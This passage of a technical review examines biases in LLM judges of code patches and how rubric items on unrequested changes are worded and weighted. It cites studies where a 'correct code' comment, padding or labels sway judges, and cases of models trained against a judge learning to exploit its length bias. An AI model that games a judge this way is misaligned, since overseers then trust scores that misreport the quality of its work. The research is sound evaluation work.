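| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
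| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models leaned toward the longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned slightly toward the shorter ones. Claude's score reflects a difference of only six pairs, so it could easily be noise. In the control, Claude and GPT-4o could still identify when a longer answer was more complete.

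The direction of the bias also depended on the prompt. The more elaborate prompt moved both Claude and GPT-4o toward longer answers. It asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and it presented each pair in both orders. Scoring completeness and depth might encourage longer answers, but the rubric can't fully explain the shift, since a prompt that asked only for reasoning had already moved GPT-4o to +0.26.

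The pairs are an imperfect test of padding because in 16 of the 50, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, which is correct for measuring length bias, but in those 16 pairs a preference for the longer answer favors the original, not added filler.

Formatting had a larger effect than length, and even a judge that is nearly indifferent to length can respond strongly to formatting. When the same content was presented as plain prose and with headings, bullets and bold text, Claude's bias toward the formatted version was +0.68 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was +0.76. On a sample of these pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

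Only ten of the 50 questions were about coding, and the answers were chat responses, not patches. The results fit Mittal and colleagues' finding that judges overvalue explanations in coding chats, but don't show how these judges would treat an extra helper function.

### Longer names and unused functions

For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each problem. Six models judged whether each program was correct, without running it or seeing a reference solution. The researchers then altered the programs without changing what they do and asked the models again.

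One test used programs with an added function that is never called. The table shows the share of Python programs that each of four of the judges accepted as correct, calculated from the judges' accuracies.

| Judge | Correct programs: original → with unused function | Incorrect programs: original → with unused function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 77.7% | 36.9% → 32.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 81.6% | 36.5% → 43.2% |
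| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 60.7% | 19.3% → 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 44.4% | 16.5% → 17.2% |

Across all the judges and languages, Moon and colleagues found no clear direction in how extra code affected acceptance. Only Gemini accepted more of both kinds of program, while GPT-4o accepted fewer of both. If judges simply rewarded extra code, they would all have accepted more of both.

The effect became clearer when they added more functions, which they tried only with Gemini and Python.

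| Unused functions | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Adding eight unused functions made the programs about six times their original length, and Gemini accepted more than half of the incorrect ones. This is strong evidence of bias in one judge, but Gemini was the judge that had already become more lenient when a single function was added. GPT-4o might have become even harsher with eight.

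The test also can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent competence. The unused functions came from working solutions to other problems, so they made the programs look more sophisticated as well as longer. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects may be mixed together.

Changing variable names had a more consistent effect. Replacing each one with 24 random letters made judges more lenient in 80% of comparisons and changed their accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points in either direction. Gemini became more lenient as the names got longer, but the effect began with two-letter names, which are shorter than many ordinary variable names, so length probably isn't the only cause.

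Adding a comment that said "correct code" had a larger effect than adding one unused function. With the comment, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 41.9% of incorrect Python programs, up from 16.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 34.7%, up from 19.3%. The comment is only two words long, so the increase comes from its reassurance rather than its length.

Judges can also change their verdicts when code changes form but not behavior. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) rewrote correct programs that a judge had already accepted, without changing their behavior. The best judge changed its verdict on 21% of the Java programs and 36% of the Python ones. The alteration was useless code in only 19% and 16% of cases, respectively. Every program started out accepted, so a verdict could only change to a rejection, and the test couldn't detect a judge that rewards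 padding. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) likewise found that all 26 judges it tested were sensitive to variable names, misleading comments and the order of the answers.

### Calling an answer detailed or refined

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) held the code fixed and changed only how the prompt described it. They used pairs of correct and incorrect answers from CodeJudgeBench, including 2,409 pairs of code repairs. In one condition, a note described the first answer as "extended, highly detailed" and the second as concise and to the point. In another, the note called the first answer a refined revision, edited for clarity and correctness, and the second an unrefined draft.

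The table shows how often each judge chose the correct repair. If a note makes the judge more likely to choose the first answer, accuracy rises when that answer is correct and falls when it's incorrect.

| Judge | Description of the first answer | Accuracy when the first answer is correct | Accuracy when the first answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | 67.4% | 49.3% |
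| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Detailed | 51.2% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Refined | 87.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Detailed | 69.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Refined | 84.0% | 67.5% |
| GPT | None | 82.9% | Not reported |
| GPT | Detailed | 77.7% | Not reported |
| GPT | Refined | 92.5% | Not reported |

Both Qwen judges shifted away from answers labeled "detailed" and toward answers labeled "refined," and the GPT results fit the same pattern. The judges apparently took a claim of careful revision, but not a claim of length, as a reason to prefer an answer. The other answer's label may also have contributed, since the detailed answer was compared with one called "concise," which is a compliment, while the refined answer was compared with an "unrefined draft."

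These results measure the effect of labels rather than patch size, since neither note made the code longer. A judge that avoids an answer described as detailed might still choose one that contains more checks. Both Qwen models are also small, and Zhao and colleagues report that a general-purpose Qwen model gave a verdict in the required format for only about 44% of inputs.

### Failed patches with high scores

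Of these studies, Faros' *The effort halo* comes closest to testing patch size directly. Faros sells tools for measuring the work of software teams, and the article describes an audit of the judge in one of its own products. The article appears to have no accompanying research paper, so the results rest on the company's account.

For each task, one model explores the repository and writes a weighted rubric, and another scores each patch from 0 to 1 without running it or knowing which model wrote it. Faros first examined patches from seven models on 217 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, looking only at patches that failed the tests. Average scores ranged from 0.68 for Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 to 0.87 for Gemini Flash 3.

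A failed patch may deserve a high score if it was nearly right, so Faros narrowed the comparison to patches that passed none of the task's tests. One model still averaged 0.86 on these patches, although it had solved only 16% of the tasks, and it outscored a model that had solved 33%. That is clearly a high score for patches that pass no tests. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an average of 0.80 for known-correct patches on public SWE-bench datasets, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

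Faros calls this an "effort halo" and attributes it to code that resembles the work of a thorough engineer. Models that scored higher than their performance warranted tended to add more logging (correlation 0.71), error handling (0.54), comments (0.50) and helper functions (0.32). If these figures compare the same seven models, none is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The company then tested whether those features caused the higher scores. A model added about nine lines of logging, four error-handling wrappers and five comments to each of 149 failed Python patches, leaving the faulty logic unchanged. Separate tests changed only the comments.

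| Change to failed patches | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Added logging, error handling and comments (Python) | −0.05 |
| Added logging, error handling and comments (TypeScript and JavaScript) | −0.07 |
| Added logging, error handling and comments (Go) | −0.03 |
| Added ordinary comments | −0.009 |
| Added comments claiming that the patch was correct | +0.003 |
| Removed the original comments | −0.006 |

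Adding signs of care to the patches lowered their scores, and larger additions lowered them more. Scores dropped most on rubric items about whether the patch stayed within the intended scope. When Faros rescored unchanged patches, the scores hardly changed, so random variation doesn't explain the drop. Claims of correctness had almost no effect, unlike in Moon and colleagues' experiment. The results may differ because the two experiments used different judges and tasks, or because Faros' judge had a rubric with specific requirements to check.

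This weakens the idea that the judge rewards visible effort. Faros concludes that the judge responds to something broader, such as how a model organizes code and chooses abstractions, but reached that conclusion by ruling out other explanations. The failed patches may also have differed in quality, since a patch can fail every test because of one small mistake or because the model misunderstood the task. Faros found that mechanical problems such as broken imports accounted for only about 1% of high-scoring failures in a second dataset, but that check doesn't cover small errors in logic.

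In the second dataset, SWE-bench Verified, Faros compared different coding systems built on the same model. Failed patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 with Agentless and 0.47 with SWE-agent, and those from GPT-4o averaged 0.61 and 0.40. Faros attributes the difference to coding style, since the model is the same. But a coding system also affects how large a patch is and how close it comes to working. In Luo and colleagues' study, SWE-agent's patches were by far the largest among the four systems whose patches were trimmed. If the versions Faros tested behaved similarly, part of the gap could be a penalty for oversized patches.

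Judges can also lean too far toward small patches. In *All that glitters*, Avraham describes a judge at AI21 Labs that strongly preferred minimal, clean patches resembling the reference solutions, even over less polished patches that worked. Such a judge would reduce over-editing but might select a neat patch that doesn't fix the bug.

### The experiment on correct patches

The studies varied different things, so their results can't be combined into one estimate of length bias.

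| Study | What changed | What the judge assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Detail, relevance and repetition | Chat answers |
| Soumik | Length, with little new content | Chat answers |
| Moon and colleagues | Variable names, comments and unused functions | Whole programs, correct and incorrect |
| Zhao and colleagues | A description of the answer | Pairs of correct and incorrect answers |
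| Faros | Logging, error handling and comments | Failed patches |

Only Faros enlarged patches. Moon and colleagues enlarged whole programs, which don't necessarily show a judge which lines are new. A patch marks its additions, which makes them easier to criticize.

None of these studies took a correct patch, added unrequested but working code, and asked a judge to choose between the two versions. That comparison matters most for training narrow fixes, and Faros' test can't substitute for it because the padded patch was still broken. A judge might tolerate extra error handling around working code but penalize it around broken code.

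*LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), an observational study of 333 revisions of contest programs, found no relationship between the size of a revision and the judged improvement (correlation 0.0007, 95% confidence interval −0.085 to 0.090). But large revisions may have fixed more bugs while also adding more needless code, and those effects could cancel out. The size of a revision also isn't the same as the length of the resulting program.

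Luo and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to inflate concise developer patches while preserving each fix, and the resulting pairs could be used for a better test. An experimenter could run the tests on both versions, discard pairs in which either fails, and show the rest to several judges in both orders. To separate length from thoroughness, a third version could add the same number of lines without looking more thorough, for instance by splitting expressions into several steps. A fourth could add code that the issue requires, to check whether the judges still recognize needed content.

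### How a bias enters the labels

Even a moderate bias matters if a judge labels training data. In a hypothetical example, a judge compares 1,000 pairs of patches that are equally good but differ in size, and it picks the larger patch 62% of the time. It produces 620 labels that favor the larger patch and 380 that favor the smaller one.

An unbiased judge that guessed at random would produce about 500 labels favoring larger edits and 500 favoring smaller ones. Its labels would be useless for teaching patch size, but they wouldn't push the model in either direction. The biased judge's labels leave a surplus of 240 in favor of larger edits. Collecting more labels from it doesn't help, because the surplus grows with the dataset.

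DPO can turn this modest surplus into a much stronger preference. Ignoring everything but size, the loss from the earlier section on training is smallest when the model's implied preference matches the labels:

σ(β × [log(p(large)/q(large)) − log(p(small)/q(small))]) = 0.62

The part in brackets equals log(0.62/0.38)/β, or 0.49/β. If the frozen copy was equally likely to write either patch, the trained model's preference depends on β as follows.

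| β | Larger patch compared with smaller patch | Share of the two that is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times as likely | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times as likely | 73% |
| 0.1 | 134 times as likely | 99% |

Zhu and colleagues used a β of 0.1. The 99% figure shows that a judge with a 62% preference doesn't necessarily produce a model with the same preference. It isn't a forecast, because training normally stops before reaching the minimum and other differences between the patches also affect the result. Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by labeling their pairs with tests and edit distance instead of a judge.

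The bias also accumulates when a judge selects one patch from several. Suppose a judge compares eight equally good patches of different sizes in a randomly drawn knockout tournament, and again prefers the larger patch in 62% of comparisons. The largest patch must win three comparisons to be selected, so its chance is 0.62³, or 23.8%.

| Number of patches | Largest selected | Smallest selected | Chance for each without bias |
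|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.0% | 38.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 38.4% | 14.4% | 25.0% |
| 8 | 23.8% | 5.5% | 12.5% |

The judge selects the larger of two patches 1.6 times as often as the smaller, and the largest of eight 4.3 times as often as the smallest. If four patches change 2, 10, 20 and 60 lines, an unbiased judge's selections average 23 lines and this judge's average about 31.

Real candidates usually differ in quality, which reduces the influence of size. Faros reports that when its judge chose among several patches for the same task, the effect of coding style was no greater than chance. Averages across tasks were more susceptible to style bias, because a model's style affects its scores on every task.

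In reinforcement learning, a model can exploit a judge's bias toward length by writing longer answers than any in the original data. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes an example outside coding, in which models trained against a small Qwen judge learned to write excessively long, repetitive replies. These replies were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had not used for training because of its cost. When they added a reward based on length, the models found other ways to exploit the judge.

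DPO has no separate reward model, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that methods like DPO develop similar length-based shortcuts when training continues for longer. Hu and colleagues found that DPO improved the win rates of Tülu 2 models, but by less when the judge compared answers of similar length. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes reward models that favor longer answers as a plausible cause of verbose code, but notes that researchers haven't studied the effect on code quality directly.

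A model reviewer can also enlarge a patch without any training, if its feedback leads the coding model to add code. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), one model reviews another's work and a third critiques the review. One task was to add a `header_rows` option to a table writer in Astropy, an astronomy library. Without the reviewer, the coding model wrote a 24-line patch that passed the tests. When the reviewer was included, its feedback included a question about what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the critic didn't reject the question as out of scope. The coding model then added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting, producing a 32-line patch that failed.

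## Wording and weighting rubric items on unrequested changes

Developers can add a scope item to a rubric so that the judge marks a patch down for needless code. It is simplest to put the item in a fixed rubric, which is the same for every task, so nobody has to write new criteria for each bug. But the item has to outweigh any credit the rest of the rubric gives for extra code, and if it is worded carelessly, the judge may penalize edits that the fix needs.

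### How other items can outweigh a scope item

The usual score is a weighted average:

S = Σ(w × s) / Σw

Here, s is a patch's score on a rubric item, from 0 to 1, and w is the item's weight. Suppose a judge applies a five-item rubric to two patches that both fix the bug.

| Item | Weight | Narrow fix | Sweeping patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Preserves existing behavior | 2 | 1 | 1 |
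| Validates input | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Documents the change | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds a test | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 5/9 = 0.56 | 9/9 = 1.00 |

The sweeping patch wins because three of the items reward work that nobody requested. With an added scope item of weight 3, the same weight as fixing the bug, the sweeping patch would still score higher, at 9/12 (0.75) against 8/12 (0.67) for the narrow fix.

With a scope item of weight w, the narrow fix scores (5 + w)/(9 + w) and the sweeping patch scores 9/(9 + w). The narrow fix therefore scores higher only if w is more than 4, the combined weight of the three items that reward extra work.

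The weight can also be too high. A patch that changes nothing preserves existing behavior and stays within scope, so it scores (2 + w)/(9 + w). If w is more than 7, this empty patch outscores the sweeping patch, even though the sweeping patch fixes the bug. With a weight of 5 or 6, the narrow fix ranks first, the sweeping patch second and the empty patch last.

Partial credit raises both limits. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) uses a graded rubric to find preference pairs in code commits. Its top level requires unnecessary edits to be "minimal or non-existent", while lower levels tolerate some. If a judge gave the sweeping patch in the invented example half credit for scope, the narrow fix would win only if w were more than 8.

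Extra weight can't compensate for a judge that misapplies the item. Suppose the judge passes 90% of narrow fixes on scope and fails 70% of sweeping patches, with independent errors. The narrow fix then wins 63% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.7), whether the item's weight is 5 or 50.

Removing the items that reward extra work is often easier. If the request doesn't call for validation, documentation or a test, the rubric can omit all three. Both patches then score 5/5, and a scope item of any weight puts the narrow fix ahead. Alternatively, the rubric can keep such items but give them little weight. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives items about tests and changelogs a weight of 1, since a correct patch may omit them.

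### Two items, a deduction or a gate

A developer could also use two scope items, subtract a fixed amount from the score, or reject any patch that goes out of scope. The table applies each option to the invented rubric. The last column shows what happens to the narrow fix if the judge wrongly finds one scope violation in it.

| Method | Narrow fix | Sweeping patch | No change at all | Narrow fix, wrongly flagged |
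|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scope item, weight 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| One scope item, weight 5 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Two scope items, weight 3 each | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Deduction of 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Pass-or-fail gate | 0.56 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |

Two items reduce the effect of a single error, but the figures apply only if the sweeping patch violates both. Suppose one item forbids rewriting unrelated code and the other forbids adding behavior that the fix doesn't need. A patch that adds input validation but rewrites nothing violates only the second. If it also includes the documentation and the test, it wins 12/15 to 11/15.

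A rubric can deduct points once per patch or once for each unrequested change. A single deduction has to exceed 4/9 (about 0.44) for the narrow fix to score higher. A deduction for each change only has to exceed what the rubric awards for that change. The rubric awards 2/9 (about 0.22) for input validation, so adding it would still raise the score slightly if the deduction were 0.20, but would lower it if the deduction were 0.25.

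*MetaCurate* (2026) combines a rubric with deductions to select coding agents' runs for training. Its initial, handwritten filter uses this formula, limited to values from 0 to 100:

score = 30 + 15m + 25ℓ − 15 × min(r, 2) − 10v

Here m is the average rubric score, ℓ is 1 if the run has a positive label, v is 1 if any rubric score is −2, and r is the number of broken rules. One rule forbids leaving debugging code in the patch. The filter accepts runs that score at least 65.

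For a run with a positive label and no rubric score of −2, m must be at least 0.67 if the run breaks no rules. Leftover debugging code raises that minimum to 1.67. If the rubric scale ends at 2, as the formula suggests, one deduction rules out all but the best runs, and two deductions rule out every run. A program checks these rules, so the deduction for debugging code doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of what is excessive.

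A gate is the strictest option. In the invented example, it ranks a patch that does nothing above one that fixes the bug with too much code. Running the tests first and applying the gate only to patches that pass would avoid this.

Even then, a gate can reject a lot of working code. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), a judge rejected 219 of 504 patches (43.5%) that had passed tests reproducing the bug, most often because they broke a rubric requirement. Some of these requirements concerned scope. Many rejections may have been justified, because a patch can pass the tests and still be incomplete, but others came from mistakes by the judge or in the rubric.

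### How Zed changed its scope rule

The developers of Zed, a code editor, use a model judge to evaluate patches from the editor's coding agent, and have tried both a deduction and a scope item. In an early version of the judge's instructions, *judge_prompt.hbs*, they listed the criteria for a task and asked for a whole-number score from 0 to 5. They warned that models sometimes change random code, and told the judge to penalize changes that the criteria don't mention.

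The judge decides the size of the penalty, so a patch could lose one point or all five for a single stray edit. The penalty also conflicts with the scale, which defines 5 as meeting all the criteria, because a patch can meet them all and still change a lot of unrelated code. The judge also doesn't see the user's request, and it is instructed to penalize a necessary edit if the author of the criteria forgot to list it.

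*Rework eval to support interpretable scores and efficient repetitions* (Brunsfeld and Scandurra, April 2025) replaced the penalty with a fixed criterion: "There are no changes unrelated to the prompt". The score is the fraction of criteria that the judge finds the patch meets. All criteria have equal weight, so the scope criterion counts for less of the score on tasks with more criteria. One task, which involved displaying the changes made by a find-and-replace tool, had two other criteria for the patch, so scope made up a third of the score. On a task with nine others, it would make up a tenth.

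Equal weight can be enough in this design because the other two criteria cover only requested work. A patch that meets both scores 3/3 if it adds nothing else and 2/3 if it adds unrelated code. However, a patch that stays within scope but misses one of those two criteria also scores 2/3.

The new instructions have a space for the user's request, but it may have been blank. The data structure Brunsfeld used to fill in the instructions has fields for the patch and the criteria, but none for the request. If so, the judge had to infer from the other criteria which changes were unrelated.

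Brunsfeld and Scandurra made the change because the old scores had no clear meaning and varied widely between runs. They attributed most of the variation to the agent rather than the judge. They don't compare how well the judge detects unrelated edits under each wording.

In *eval*, Zubiaga, Feldman and colleagues then had the judge mark each criterion true or false separately, and removed the fixed scope criterion. In later code, *instance.rs*, the score is the percentage of criteria the patch meets. Scope therefore counts only on tasks whose authors include a criterion for it.

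### BigCodeArena and Orchard

*BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where people run programs written by two models and vote for the better one. The researchers also asked model judges to compare the programs, mainly on whether each one implements every requested feature "without adding or omitting functionality".

This wording treats additions and omissions as equally serious, but the rest of the prompt doesn't. It describes complete and accurate implementation as the most critical factor and later includes a question about how completely each program addresses the request. It doesn't mention additions again, so a judge could reasonably treat a missing feature as worse than an unrequested one.

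"Functionality" also covers only what a program does. In Zhu and colleagues' examples of over-editing, it would cover the added plot legend and the changed log format. It wouldn't cover a renamed variable or a rewritten loop that gives the same results. Missing such edits is a smaller problem on BigCodeArena, where users mostly ask for new programs such as web pages and games, than in a rubric for bug fixes.

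Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, include minimality in a rubric that provides a reward for reinforcement learning. The rubric scores a coding agent's whole run and gives most of the weight to how well the agent checks its own work:

reward = 0.85 × self-verification + 0.15 × patch quality

Minimality is only one part of patch quality. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an advantage of 0.18 in self-verification outweighs the largest possible difference in patch quality. An agent that writes a sweeping patch but checks its work somewhat better can therefore receive a higher reward than one that writes a narrow fix. The reward could encourage larger patches if agents leave their test scripts in the repository, as some systems in Luo and colleagues' study did.

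Peng and colleagues wanted the reward to give an agent feedback on its checking during a long run, because passing or failing the tests shows little about which steps were useful. The weights make more sense for that purpose, but they would be a poor choice for a judge meant mainly to reduce over-editing.

### Testing the wording on a fix that needs a second file

The `total` function from the first section can show how much the wording matters. Suppose it is in `stats.py` and still leaves out the last number. Someone has worked around the bug in another file, `report.py`:

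```python
grand_total = total(prices) + prices[-1]
```

Once `total` works, this line counts the last price twice, so a correct patch must change both files, although the user's request mentions only `total`. The table shows how a judge would assess three versions of this patch if it applied each wording literally. These assessments are interpretations of the wording, not experimental results.

| Wording | Changes both files | Also adds a test of `total` | Also adds a `None` check |
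|---|---|---|---|
| The patch is minimal | Unclear | Fails | Fails |
| The patch contains nothing that the user didn't request | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The criteria mention every change (Zed's first rule, with criteria that mention only the loop in `total`) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| No change is unrelated to the request (Zed's second rule) | Passes | Passes | Unclear |
| The patch adds or omits no functionality (BigCodeArena) | Passes | Passes | Fails |
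| The patch has no renaming, reformatting, new checks or new helper functions | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Every change is requested or needed for a correct fix, except tests of the fix | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A rubric item can ask for a "minimal" patch or for one with "nothing unrequested". "Minimal" could mean the smallest patch or the smallest correct patch. For example, a patch that changes only `stats.py` is smaller than the correct one but breaks the report. The word is also hard to apply because almost any patch can be shortened a little. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, asking one model for the smallest possible patch worked well, but that model only had to aim for a small patch, while a judge has to decide whether a patch is small enough.

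"Nothing unrequested" is clearer but too strict. Suppose the scope item in the five-item rubric has a weight of 5. The correct patch fails that item because it edits `report.py`, and it scores 5/14 (0.36). A patch that changes only `stats.py` passes the item and scores 8/14 (0.57), even if the judge detects that it breaks the report. Exempting necessary edits raises the correct patch to 10/14 (0.71).

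*CodeUltraFeedback* (2024) includes an early exemption of this kind, allowing a model to depart from its instructions only if this is "absolutely necessary" or the user asks for it. Zed's *Leaked Prompts*, which instructs the agent rather than the judge, calls for minimal changes but also updates to tests, documentation and calling code when they are part of the requested change. "Needed for a correct fix" is safer wording, because a judge might not consider the edit to `report.py` part of a request that mentions only `total`.

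An exemption helps only if the judge can tell which edits are necessary. The correct patch includes the old line in `report.py`, so the judge can see why it was edited. But a patch that changes only `stats.py` doesn't show `report.py` at all. A judge that sees only the request and the patch could conclude that existing behavior is intact and give this patch 10/14 too. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* limits its judge to these two sources, so it requires items that the judge can check by reading the patch. A judge would need access to the repository or the results of a test that covers the report to catch the missing edit.

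A list of forbidden changes gives the judge something specific to look for. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) names wrong-layer fixes, unrelated edits and scope creep, though the last two are fairly general. More specific categories seem workable, since the five models that labelled repairs for Zhu and colleagues agreed well on most kinds of over-editing.

The list in the table gives the right answers here, but partly by luck. If the bug were a crash when `xs` is `None`, the fix would need a new check and would fail under the list. The list also doesn't cover changes to a log's format. Named changes are therefore safer as examples of a general rule than as the whole rule. Fixing an unrelated bug would be a useful example, because a judge could easily mistake it for a bonus. Zed tells its agent not to fix such bugs, but lets it mention them in its final message.

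It is better for a scope item to exempt only tests of the requested behavior. With no exemption, the item could mostly penalize tests, since these make up most of the extra lines in agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified. It could also contradict the rest of the rubric. In the invented example, a narrow fix with a test would gain one point for the test and lose five for going out of scope. Exempting every test, however, would allow unrelated tests and leftover scripts.

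All three versions of Zed's instructions require the judge to analyze the patch "hunk by hunk". A hunk is a block of nearby changes, and checking each one makes it harder to overlook a stray edit in a long patch. However, the hunk in `report.py` might look unrelated if the judge considers it alone, so it is more useful to ask what would go wrong without each change. The last price would count twice without the edit to `report.py`, while removing the `None` check would cause no problem unless some caller passes `None`.

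The judge also needs to assess the individual changes within each hunk. Only one unchanged line separates the `None` check from the corrected loop in `total`, so Git would normally show them as a single hunk. If the judge accepts the whole hunk because it contains the fix, it will miss the unneeded check. This could be a common error, since agents often put unneeded code close to the fix.

### Which wordings researchers have tested

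BigCodeArena provides the most direct comparison with people's choices. Zhuo and colleagues measured how well model judges predicted 4,731 human votes. They used macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to wins for the first program, wins for the second, and ties. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Judge | Code only | Code and results of running it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.4% | 48.9% |
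| GPT-4.1 | 45.0% | 50.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48.9% | 56.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 46.7% | 39.6% |

Most of these judges did better when they could see the results of running the programs. Both prompts contained the phrase about adding or omitting functionality, so the comparison can't show whether the phrase helped. A judge could also match people's votes by recognizing which program works, without considering unrequested features.

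The evidence from Orchard is also indirect. After training with the rubric-based reward, Peng and colleagues' agent solved 69.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. That score measures correctness, so it doesn't show whether the small weight on patch quality made patches narrower. The *Themis* rubric helped produce training data for reward models. Paul and colleagues drew that data from commits that changed a single file, so it can't show how a judge would treat a necessary edit to a second file.

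Zed's wordings have been used in practice, but the descriptions of its changes don't include measurements of how well the judge detected unrelated edits. The wording in the last row of the table above is an untested illustration that combines the exemptions.

Faros' padding experiment offers some evidence that a judge can act on scope items, but it used failed patches and a rubric written separately for each task. A direct test of a fixed item would have the same judge compare pairs of working patches twice, once with the item in its rubric and once without, and count how often its choice changed. The test would also need correct fixes that span several files, to measure how often the item leads the judge to penalize a necessary edit.

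## Rubrics written for each task and their errors about scope

A fixed scope item can forbid unnecessary changes, but it doesn't specify which changes a particular bug requires. For example, the correct fix for `total` also had to change `report.py`. Someone who had read the repository could write an item that names both files. Two research teams have had a coding agent read the repository and write a new rubric for each task. These items are easier to check, but they often describe one particular fix, so an equally narrow patch can lose points for making the change somewhere else.

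### How an agent writes a rubric

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI introduced the method in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. They give Claude Sonnet 4.5 an issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix. Claude can search files and run commands, but it can't see the developer's patch, the benchmark's tests or the project's history. It writes a list of yes-or-no items covering four axes and gives each item a weight from 1 to 3.

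| Axis | Number of items | What the items check |
|---|---|---|
| File change | 4 to 8 | Edits are minimal, local and sufficient |
| Spec alignment | 3 to 6 | The patch does what the issue asks |
| Integrity | 3 to 6 | The patch doesn't weaken tests, rename things in bulk or change dependencies needlessly |
| Runtime | 3 to 6 | The code should behave correctly when it runs |

GPT-5 then reads the issue, the patch and the items, and marks each item as passed or failed without running any code. The score is the weighted average described in the previous section. If all items had the same weight, file change would make up between 18% and 47% of the score.

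The prompt's instruction for that axis is to "Penalize unrelated file churn; reward minimal, reversible diffs tied to the stated bug." But the agent must also avoid generic items and tie every item to exact file paths and names, because the judge can't look at the repository.

One example is a bug in how a parser handles comparisons such as "less than". Given only the issue, a model wrote a rubric item that requires a patch to change the code for these operators without touching unrelated ones. After reading the repository, it wrote an item that requires a new `visit_Compare` method in the `EvaluateFalseTransformer` class. The second item is much easier for a judge to check, but the first, though vaguer, states the scope better because any narrow fix can satisfy it.

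### Choosing one patch from sixteen

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the rubrics on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two Qwen models each wrote 16 patches per issue, and each selection method chose one of the 16. The table shows how often the chosen patch resolved the issue.

| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
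| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics achieved 63% of the possible improvement over random choice for Qwen3-32B and 56% for Qwen3-Coder. When Claude wrote the rubrics from the issue alone, without reading the repository, the results fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder and by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B, which put Qwen3-32B slightly below its result with no rubric.

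Writing a rubric costs about 25 cents, and grading a patch costs about a third of a cent. Scale Labs describes writing the rubric as a one-time cost and recommends a lighter model for grading. Using GPT-5 mini as the judge reduced the Qwen3-Coder result from 54.2% to 52.6%.

These percentages measure whether the chosen patches worked, not whether they were small. The scores are more informative about scope. Among Qwen3-32B's patches, a randomly chosen passing patch had an 88.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failing one. Passing patches received nearly full marks for spec alignment and integrity but lost points on file change, which Raghavendra and colleagues attribute to edits that were wider than necessary.

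### Developers' patches also lose points

Developers' own patches averaged 0.82 on the rubrics that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, and they also repeatedly lost points on file change. Raghavendra and colleagues explain that the rubric items can be stricter than the developer's fix about where and how widely to edit.

This makes it harder to interpret the points deducted from models' patches. A patch can fail a file-change item by rewriting an unrelated module or by putting a one-line fix in a different function from the one the agent expected, and the score doesn't show which happened. If a developer used such scores to label preference pairs, a model trained on those pairs could learn to guess the expected location instead of editing less.

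Raghavendra and colleagues examined 100 tasks to find out how often strict scoring was justified. They looked for patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, and had GPT-5 classify the failed items.

| Items examined | Useful | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Failed items on patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 | 54% | 46% |
| Items that supported the verdict when the rubric and tests agreed | 78% | 22% |

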